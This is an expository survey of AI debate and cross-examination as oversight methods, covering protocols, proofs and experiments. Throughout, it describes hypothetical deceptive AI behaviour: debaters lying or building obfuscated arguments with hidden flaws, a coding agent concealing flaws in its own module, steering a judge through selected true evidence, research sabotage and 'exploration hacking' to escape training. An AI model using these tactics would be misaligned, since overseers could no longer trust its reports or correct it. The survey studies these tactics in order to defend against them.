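In the iceberg debate, the honest debater hardly needs to predict answers, because it can ask and wait. In the puzzle, Bob cannot ask about all 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, so he must already know where Alice's table breaks a rule. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of each other and that each therefore knows everything the other knows. But even identical models may spend their effort on opposite sides of a question and never work out each other's arguments, and a rival from another company would also have different training.

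The same assumption may leave the game without an equilibrium. A liar wants its copies to tell the same story, but one its rival can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Teammates must choose the same move or lose, all four players think alike, and no team can confer in secret. A team that always plays rock will lose once the other learns to play paper, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. A liar in training might likewise keep changing its story as its rival learned to refute each version. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibria, which would undermine any argument that training will settle on honest play.

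The judge also has to treat a contradiction as decisive. In this debate format, she assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so clear evidence of a lie settles the debate. If she excused contradictions more than half the time, a liar who was always caught would still win most debates. She must also distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording. But if she reliably rewards only complete honesty during training, a model that lies often may gain nothing by lying a little less, and so may never learn to stop.

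An honest agent can contradict itself by accident, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose each copy of an honest agent gives a stray answer 2 per cent of the time. A rival that can ask ten copies and show only the worst reply has about an 18 per cent chance of producing a false contradiction, rising to about 87 per cent over ten such questions. The engineer could require the rival to show all ten replies and count a contradiction only when at least three support each answer. The honest agent would then fail on fewer than one in a thousand questions, while a liar whose copies were equally likely to give either answer would fail on 89 per cent of them.

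Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, find the same trade-off in a setting with one model, a human checker and no rival model. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. The checker may also make mistakes, particularly when tired or unfamiliar with the subject, so more questions do not always make a review more reliable.

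### The trials with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues drew most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. They wanted questions that their debaters understood well but intelligent judges often got wrong. They aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after spending at most ten minutes reading and deciding.

The researchers first planned to collect many judgements from online workers and compare them with those of people who had seen no debate or only a single explanation. But the workers tended to rush, and even more capable judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reach reliable verdicts. So the researchers dropped the statistical comparison and tested new rules mostly among themselves, looking for an advantage large enough to be obvious to everyone taking part.

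The researchers report only an impression that cross-examination "seems to help in practice". They give no accuracy figure, and the 90 per cent was only a goal. Their trials are better evidence of the problem than of cross-examination as a solution. The iceberg argument shows in detail how a debater can exploit an ambiguous word, but the people who judged cross-examination promising had also designed it.

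The trials also could not use real copies, since nobody can restore a person to an earlier state of mind. In one substitute, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the disputed claim. The opponent commits to an answer, and the two debaters replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a debater who is losing could keep asking to go back.

Another version uses teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. When a debater is challenged, their absent partner answers the same question after seeing the debate only up to the disputed claim. The challenger's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version. An obvious weakness is that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning would gain by making a challenge.

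Barnes and colleagues next studied obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid them, but it drops the exchange of counterarguments. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem how to restore counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without losing that protection.

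## Where cross-examination stops working

Cross-examination catches a debater that shifts the meaning of a claim, but it doesn't help against an argument in which every claim is clear and every copy of the debater gives the same answer. OpenAI's team encountered such arguments in its trials with human debaters, and Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described them as obfuscated arguments.

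### A flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument supports a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. A few of its steps are false, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument has too many steps to search.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A quick test shows that the product is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. A dishonest debater claims that the product is prime. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which, because if it could, it could find the factor. It picks a range at random, and the dishonest debater splits that range again. After ten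 splits there are 1,024 possible ranges, and the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having reached the one that contains the factor.

Questioning copies of the liar exposes nothing here, because they all give the same precise meaning for "no factor in this range". If the honest debater asks where the factor is, every copy can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the liar can reply that this proof also contains a mistake it cannot locate. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a debater who insists that it contains an error somewhere.

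Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor, so the failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. For every physics problem they were studying, however, they could build an obfuscated argument that they could not tell apart from an honest one.

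A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will end up. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. The first step fails if A is false, and the second fails if A is true. The debater can defend each step in the same way, so ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

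Honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two in which about 30 claims covered less than half of the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims each have a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 74 per cent.

In the security review, a rival might recognise that the service is unsafe because it has seen thousands of similar ones. The coding agent argues that each of its 1,000 modules is sound, but the rival can attack only one and has no basis for choosing a flawed one. Barnes and Christiano think debate is poorly suited to this kind of knowledge, which comes from patterns in many examples rather than a chain of steps.

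They conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions whose supporting argument the debaters could check in full. With unlimited computing power, cross-examination covers the much larger class NEXP. There is less evidence about how often the problem arises, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later suggested that obfuscation may often be hard, because the debater has to spread the chance of error over many steps. This is easy in arguments about a number's factors but may not be in other subjects.

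### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge checks one disputed step of a fully written argument. This prevents flaws from being hidden. The design is called doubly efficient because both the judge and the honest debater can do their work efficiently.

The liar in the factor example can no longer claim that a whole range contains no factors, because it would have to show a division for every number in the range, and there are too many. If it writes out a shorter argument instead, its rival can check each step and find the false one. For steps with definite answers, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

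An honest debater's work grows slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The debaters must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step. In the security review, the coding agent would have to document how and why every part of the service works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

When steps are uncertain, the method must meet a further condition, because small errors in a million judgements can add up and reverse the conclusion. The 2023 paper measures this risk with a number K. A small change in the judgements changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of human ratings grows with K², so the method saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps, T. For a million steps, K would have to be well below 1,000.

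### Putting a probability on each part

The main attraction of debate is that the debaters only have to expand the part in dispute, and writing everything out gives that up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores this advantage by changing the rival's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

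Suppose the engineer agrees to call the payment service safe if at least two of its three safeguards work: the login check, the database permissions and the encryption of stored records. Alice says that the service is safe. She can earn points at three stages, and Bob loses whatever she earns:

1. Bob states the probability that the service is safe. A random draw with that probability comes up "safe" or "unsafe", and Alice gets 4 points if it matches her claim.
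2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. Bob then states how likely each combination of working safeguards is, which implies a new probability that the service is safe. On average, Alice gets 6 points times the change from his old figure, counted as positive if she named the right direction and negative if not.
3. Alice picks a safeguard and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low. The judge checks it, and Alice gets 9 points times Bob's error, again with the sign depending on her direction.

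The table shows Alice's average points. In the first three rows, all the safeguards work. In the other rows, two have failed, and neither debater can tell which ones.

| Case | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says safe; Bob agrees | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Alice says safe; Bob says 0.4 and keeps to it | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Alice says safe; Bob says 0.4, then accepts all three safeguards | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 5.2 |
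| Alice says safe; Bob says 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice admits the service is unsafe; Bob says 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, Bob gives a 40 per cent chance that all three safeguards work and a 60 per cent chance that some pair has failed, with each pair equally likely. Each safeguard then has a 60 per cent chance of working, which matches his opening figure, so he loses nothing at stage 2. But the judge finds that the safeguard works, and he loses 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 points. If he drops his doubts at stage 2, he loses the same 3.6 points for contradicting himself. Either way, he loses more than the 2.4 points his false opening saved him.

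The fourth row shows the obfuscated argument. Bob knows that two safeguards have failed but not which two, so he gives each a one-in-three chance of working. Alice doesn't know which two failed either, so she can't predict whether any of his estimates is too high or too low. She therefore earns nothing on average, even though Bob never found the flaw.

If Alice could identify the safeguard that still works, she would pick it and gain 9 × 2/3 = 6 points, more than she would get by being honest. Bob therefore has to know whatever she can work out about the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who leaves her almost no such advantage and needs only a limited amount of extra computation. However, the proof constructs Bob by correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has. It therefore shows that such a Bob exists, but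 training would still have to produce him. The computation he needs also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

### Why a delicate argument loses

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's true answer with probability at most ε changes the main conclusion with probability at most ρε. With three working safeguards, ρ is 1.5, so Bob, who understated each safeguard by 0.4 in the table, could understate the safety of the service by 0.6. The payments at the three stages grow by the same factor of 1.5, so that exposing an error late makes up for what Alice lost to it earlier.

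Suppose the service is safe only if all 100 of its modules are sound. A dishonest Bob can say that it is certainly unsafe because exactly one module is faulty, and that each module is equally likely to be the faulty one. He then gives every module a 99 per cent chance of being sound, so even if they are all sound, he is only one percentage point off on whichever module Alice picks. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw. Here ρ is 100, and the protocol rejects both arguments because it cannot distinguish them.

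It therefore errs on the side of safety, but much security work has this form, since an attacker needs only one way in. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent supply enough overlapping tests that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. For mathematical subclaims, where one false step can ruin a proof, they suggest computer-checkable proofs.

The incentive result is also weaker than dominance. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first, and honesty is best for her because Bob will adapt to whatever she does. In training, Bob would therefore need several updates for each of Alice's. The guarantee covers her average accuracy over many questions, so she may still gain from a false answer to a particular question.

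The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the revised paper of July 2026 lists them as co-authors. They then helped design a successor.

### Committing to an answer on each part

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but replaces Bob's estimates with a random check. In its October 2026 protocol, Alice splits her main claim into subclaims and answers each one. She loses at once if her answers don't imply the main claim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers, and Alice also loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and they repeat the process on it until a person can judge what remains.

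Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. In their example, Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a modelling assumption, and everyone has agreed to follow the majority. If the majority is in fact against it, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. If Bob checks a random paper from the two-thirds she listed, he finds a misreported one with a probability of at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4, without needing to know which papers are suspect. If she instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one mistake could reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

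For other rules, Bob solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to decide how often to draw each subclaim. If a claim is false, the subclaim he draws from it is then also false with probability at least 1/ρ. With d levels of subclaims, one run catches a liar with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

The guaranteed chance of catching a false answer shrinks quickly as levels are added. With ρ at 4 and five levels, it is 1 in 1,024 per run, so the engineer would need about 3,070 runs to be 95 per cent sure of catching one. That is still far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a five-level argument with 99 subclaims at each split. If she ran the debate only once, the deterrence condition for slashing would require a stake of more than 10,240 points against a gain of 10.

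In return, the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Following the rules honestly is also a dominant strategy for both debaters. Li and colleagues say this should make training more stable, but they report no experiments.

Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and split the argument in a way that stays within the limit at every level. For example, if two of the three safeguards work, the service is safe by the engineer's rule, but an error about either working safeguard would reverse the verdict, so ρ is 2. If the limit is 1.5, Alice loses even though she is right.

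The theory also defines a final claim as true if the judge says it is. Suppose instead that a tired judge independently rejects one true claim in 1,000. Over 3,070 runs, an honest Alice would have about a 95 per cent chance of losing at least once. The engineer could not treat a single loss as proof of a lie and would have to compare the number of losses with the number she would expect from an honest debater.

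Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for rulings can do much better. With ρ at 4 and five levels, any method that is right 95 per cent of the time needs at least about 920 rulings, even if the rival is honest and can see the whole argument. Lowering that number would require a further assumption about how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes a different approach to efficient checking, using a single prover and no rival.

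### A false story that holds together

A liar that prepares one account well and sticks to it passes every test of consistency, and so does an honest agent whose mistaken beliefs are coherent. For example, the coding agent might wrongly believe that a software library rejects expired sessions. All its copies will then say so, and its claims about the login page, the mobile app and the administration tool will be consistent because they rest on the same mistake.

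A reader who commented on the post by Barnes and Christiano thought that most real disagreements are like this. The reader argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, with each belief explaining away the contradictions that another would cause. The reader gave examples from religion and politics but did not test the claim. Still, cross-examination does have this limit, because finding a contradiction shows that something in an account is false, but a consistent account can be false too.

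One argument for cross-examination is that a false account must conflict with the facts at some point. The rival can run an expired session through the library and show the judge what happens. This works if the rival knows or suspects the mistake and the judge can recognise the evidence. A rival who shares the mistaken belief would have no reason to run the test.

More debate does not help when the judge shares the false belief. If 60 per cent of raters accept a false statement, a majority vote of 101 independent raters would accept it about 98 per cent of the time, so a larger panel makes the wrong answer more likely.

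Stability gives some protection against scattered mistakes. With ρ at 4, if each final claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of a wrong ruling, the errors overturn the claim one level up at most 4 per cent of the time, and the claim two levels up at most 16 per cent. This holds even if the errors tend to occur together. Stability does not protect against a mistake that affects most of the evidence, such as when every paper in a review relies on the same faulty instrument. The judge would then approve whichever paper Bob drew.

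The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open what debate can verify when the judge gets some questions wrong, either at random or in the worst possible cases. The 2025 paper still lists systematic human error as a problem for future work.

### True statements that mislead

A debater can also mislead without saying anything false. The coding agent might correctly report that it ran 212 tests and all of them passed, and the engineer might wrongly infer that the tests covered the whole service. If the debate can continue only on one of the stated claims, the rival has no false claim to challenge.

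Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to each round: given everything the debaters have said, which answer is better? The rival can choose to debate that question and point out that none of the tests touched the administration tool. This helps when the misleading impression affects the verdict, but it gives the rival no reason to object to a misleading impression about something else.

Holland and colleagues address this second problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, posted in September 2026. Many arguments can usually support a correct verdict, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. The paper gives the debater a task objective Φ, such as winning, and a latent objective Ψ, which depends on what else the judge learns. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on the latent objective, while keeping its expected task success above a required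 level. It can do this in any debate with several good ways to win.

One of their examples is a search that must return any one marked item from a list. One half of the list holds three-quarters of the marked items, but the judge doesn't know which half. A fair random search returns an item from the fuller half 75 per cent of the time. After seeing one correct answer, the judge can therefore be 75 per cent confident, up from 50, that it came from the fuller half. A searcher that can favour one half can strengthen or weaken that signal while returning only correct answers.

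The engineer could have the same problem if she asked for one real flaw in the code. An agent that wanted to protect its own module could always report a flaw in someone else's. Each report would be accurate, so cross-examination would confirm it, and the verdict of "unsafe" would be correct. But she would get the wrong idea of where the flaws are.

The main theorem concerns small shifts in stated probabilities, like those in the bridge example. Shifts below a certain size change the debater's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The information they convey grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, up to a ceiling. With the paper's constants, though, the shift must stay below about 0.0004 even for the least sensitive arguments. At that size, the number of rounds times the square of the shift reaches 1 only after about six million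 rounds. A debater could probably convey information much faster by choosing which true evidence to present.

The theorem also measures how much the transcript reveals about a hidden fact, whether or not anyone notices. Revealing a fact is not the same as deceiving the judge, who may be glad to learn, for example, that a debate about an unsafe bridge also reveals poor maintenance. Holland and colleagues mention that a debater could instead aim to move the judge towards a chosen belief, but they do not analyse that case.

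They argue that a penalty for inaccurate probabilities would not be enough, because the debater might gain more from its latent objective than it loses to the penalty. They propose a challenge to the debater's average error over recent rounds. With this challenge, an unbiased debater has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning a debate in which it is right, while one with a persistent bias has at most a 1 in 150 chance. But a debater that leaned one way in odd rounds and the other way in even rounds would keep its average error near zero. The challenge also does not restrict which true evidence a debater selects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly list information hidden in subclaims as an open problem for prover-estimator debate.

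### Comparing the protocols

The formal protocols differ mainly in how they handle obfuscated arguments. They all rely on a person's judgement for the last step, and they constrain the verdict more than the choice of evidence.

| Protocol | Sense in which honesty is best | Work for the honest side | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with cross-examination | Perfect play by both debaters | No limit | Any claim in NEXP, even if its proof is exponentially long |
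| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest side has a strategy that beats any opponent, or wins at least 60 per cent of the time if steps are uncertain | Write out or check every step | Claims with an argument short enough to write out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate | Stackelberg equilibrium, on average over questions | Alice answers her subclaims; Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round | Claims that Alice can split into stable parts and answer |
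| Protocol of Li and colleagues | Dominant strategy, on every question | Alice answers her subclaims; the debaters repeat the debate about ρᵈ times | The same as for prover-estimator debate |

The engineer might decide that the module that handles card numbers justifies a complete written argument, and use doubly-efficient debate for it. She could use one of the last two protocols for the whole service only if the service's safety rested on overlapping safeguards, so she would have to ask for those safeguards when she commissioned the work.

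## What debate and cross-examination experiments have found

In theory, the debate protocols produce honest answers if the debaters play well and the judge makes few mistakes. Experiments have tested parts of this claim. Some test whether questioning exposes a false answer, some test whether a debate helps a weaker judge, and a few test whether training on the judge's verdicts makes a model more honest. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a critic might help the engineer judge today's coding agent, but an agent trained to win her approval might learn to get past both her and the critic.

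### Questioning a model about its own claim

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested cross-examination modelled on the courtroom. One language model, the examinee, makes a factual claim, and another, the examiner, questions it over as many as five rounds, then rules the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner has no reference works to consult, so it looks for conflicting answers. After one examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus.

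The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. The models were GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, which much stronger models have long since replaced. The table shows the results when GPT-3 examined its own claims.

| Question set | False claims caught by asking "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by one examination | Share of rejected claims that were false (one examination) |
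|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 17.9% | 69.9% | 78.8% |
| TriviaQA | 19.8% | 64.6% | 81.6% |
| Natural Questions | 20.7% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| PopQA | 22.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |

An overseer who slashed deposits based on the examiner's verdicts would also need to know how often the examiner rejects true claims. About 74 per cent of GPT-3's claims on TriviaQA were true, which implies that the examiner wrongly rejected about 5 per cent of the true ones. On Natural Questions, where only half the claims were true, it wrongly rejected about 28 per cent of the true ones. For a gain of 10 points, the deterrence condition would then require a stake of about 17 on TriviaQA and 26 on Natural Questions. But these rates come from a model whose false claims were mostly honest mistakes, and an agent with a deposit to protect might answer more carefully.

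Cohen and colleagues also told the models to give wrong answers. GPT-3 rejected 66 to 98 per cent of these claims, and ChatGPT 84 to 98 per cent. Every claim in this set was false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. The models also had nothing to gain from defending the false answers.

It is unclear how much the follow-up questions helped. On Natural Questions, GPT-3's F1 score (which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right) was 68.5 after a single examination with follow-up questions and 68.3 without them. Running the examination with follow-up questions three times and taking the majority verdict raised the score to 78.0. Across the four sets, leaving out the follow-up questions lowered the single-run score by 0.2 to 3.9 points, so repetition may explain most of the difference between 68.3 and 78.0.

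The examiner often missed a false claim because the examinee's other answers supported it. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand. In about 80 per cent of those in which the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. They suspect that the model held mutually consistent false beliefs. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. Both answers are true of a cube, but an octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

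The examinee could also see its earlier answers, which made it easier to stay consistent. The separate copies that Barnes and colleagues proposed to question would not have this advantage.

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system to write better questions. It breaks a model's explanation into simple statements, looks for related ones, and turns them into yes-or-no questions with the answers a consistent model should give. In one example, the model had to say which of two people at a charity dinner was giving. The first was donating items for auction, and the second was handing out flyers. The model explained that the first was giving items and the second was giving information, then chose the second. The system asked whether donating items counts as giving.

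Human raters gave top marks to 45.0 per cent of the best version's questions and 38.3 per cent of those from the best language model working alone. With only 20 starting questions, chance could easily produce this gap. A top mark meant only that a question *could* reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. Villa and colleagues did not measure how many false explanations the questions exposed.

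### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Two early studies used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. The debaters and advisers could read the whole passage, while the judge saw only the parts they quoted. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between language models did improve accuracy over consultancy, whether the judges were people or weaker models. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

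Hiding the passage makes these results hard to apply to the security review. A debater may help the judge by quoting a sentence she was not allowed to read, whereas the engineer can open any file. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in which the judge had all the information but less ability. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of differing strength judged.

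Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. However, the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that simply trusted it would have done no better than chance. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

Debate compared less favorably with letting the judge answer without help. On the reading tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did better still when they could read the passage themselves. On text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the other two judges, the weakest one and the same model as the debaters, did worse. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

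The experiments also covered cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to real work, where a coding agent normally defends its own code. Judges believed an adviser about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates they caught far more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, the model's own choice was right 84 per cent of the time, about five times as often as it was wrong. Each percentage point of accuracy lost on right choices therefore cancelled about five points gained on wrong ones. An engineer who worries more about a break-in than a delay might still accept that tradeoff.

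### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed another weakness of the earlier comparisons by not making any model defend an answer it thought was wrong. A proposer solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

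They tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score in three:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
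| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. An overseer that slashed based on these verdicts could therefore require a smaller stake.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving the criticism, which it treated as testimony to summarise. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting only one would be enough.

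The engineer could test both conditions before relying on a critic. She could give it a set of finished reviews with known flaws and compare its verdicts with hers, then check whether she still opens the code after reading its criticism.

A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues found in preliminary tests that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect, and Khan and colleagues had already found the same with both human and AI judges.

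These experiments test a judge's questions, whereas Barnes and colleagues let a debater question earlier copies of its opponent. None of these debate experiments compares debates with and without that rule, so they do not isolate what cross-examination adds. Cross-examination would also be of little use in their tasks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, which leaves little room for ambiguous wording.

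### Judges who already hold a view

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for their answers before and after a debate, because a judge who answers correctly afterward may have known the answer already. They also arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. This let them count how often debate corrected a mistaken judge and how often it misled one who had been right.

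The study, posted in October 2026, covers ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Some participants, for example, believed that no supersonic aircraft had ever existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three short turns each, without knowing what the human judge believed. Each judge saw only one debate.

Among people, debate raised the share of right answers from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, the share went from 51 to 49 per cent. These percentages correspond to groups of 92 and 80 people, respectively. The debate group began below 50 per cent, so its score would also have risen on average if people had merely lost confidence in a wrong belief and guessed. Given the small group sizes, its final score is not clearly better than chance or than the adviser group's score. The result is good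 evidence that people's answers improve after a debate, but weaker evidence that those answers end up reliable.

Combining individual answers by majority vote raised the share of right verdicts from 43 to 63 per cent. Letting groups discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement. People who were more confident were also right more often. In the pooled results from two of the experiments, 61 per cent of people were right after the debate, compared with 74 per cent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

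The AI judges began with much better answers than the people, probably because they had met the facts in training:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
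| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title overstates these results, since GPT-5.2 did correct some of its judgements. The experimenters also tested judges whose instructions included a general belief, which was true for half of the judges and false for the other half. In that test, debate also helped GPT-4o (from 54 to 61 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50 to 60). It did not help Claude Sonnet 4 overall, as judges with a true belief improved slightly and those with a false one got worse. The experimenters told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it for strong reasons, so a judge that kept a false belief may just have been answering from that point of view as instructed.

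Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but able to follow them. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern two years earlier. Neither study isolated the effect of the gap in ability, and people differ from language models in many other ways. For the security review, the safest reading is that an AI judge needs its own test before it replaces the engineer, because the scores of models that started at similar levels moved in opposite directions.

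### The step from equilibrium to training

The models in all these judging experiments had no training in debate; the experimenters instructed them to argue. The theory, however, concerns agents that have learned to debate well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate training to make an agent safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

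The argument holds only if training brings the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game, where neither could do much better with any other strategy. Honest play in that equilibrium must also keep the share of mistakes below a known limit, and training must continue once the agent is at work to keep it there. Finally, the setting must tolerate that many mistakes. At a limit of 1 per cent, an agent that writes 10,000 reports could still get 100 wrong, which might be acceptable for research notes but not for releases of payment software.

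Training may stop short of equilibrium because it can only reinforce behaviour that a model tries. If the rival in the security review never mentions one kind of flaw, the judge never rewards it for pointing out such flaws, and the coding agent never learns that hiding them is risky. Buhl and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for cases where a model avoids a rewarding strategy to keep training from reinforcing it.

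They suggest several ways to look for the problem. One is to stop training Alice, the agent that makes the claims, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back a better way to play. They say that no known method can yet guarantee enough exploration, and that nobody could currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

### Models that did not learn the game

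Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used QuALITY questions to train language models on prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover defended one possible answer and repeatedly chose a subclaim to split further until the remaining claim was simple. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, then ruled on that claim by majority vote over several checks.

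The prover and estimator both began as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and were then trained separately. The estimator was penalized by its Brier score, with the stronger model's rulings treated as the truth. It was updated after every training round, for at most 100 rounds. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning and updated only every fifth round, at most 20 times. It was rewarded for finding subclaims the estimator got wrong and for reaching correct answers.

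Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's barely changed. Guan and Hou also tried Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but the estimator's Brier score still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

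A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests what went wrong. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put the probability of each near 0.5. An estimator that always gives 0.5 provides the judge with no information. It is also easy to beat, because a prover that knew whether even one of its subclaims was true could pick that one and gain from the estimator's error.

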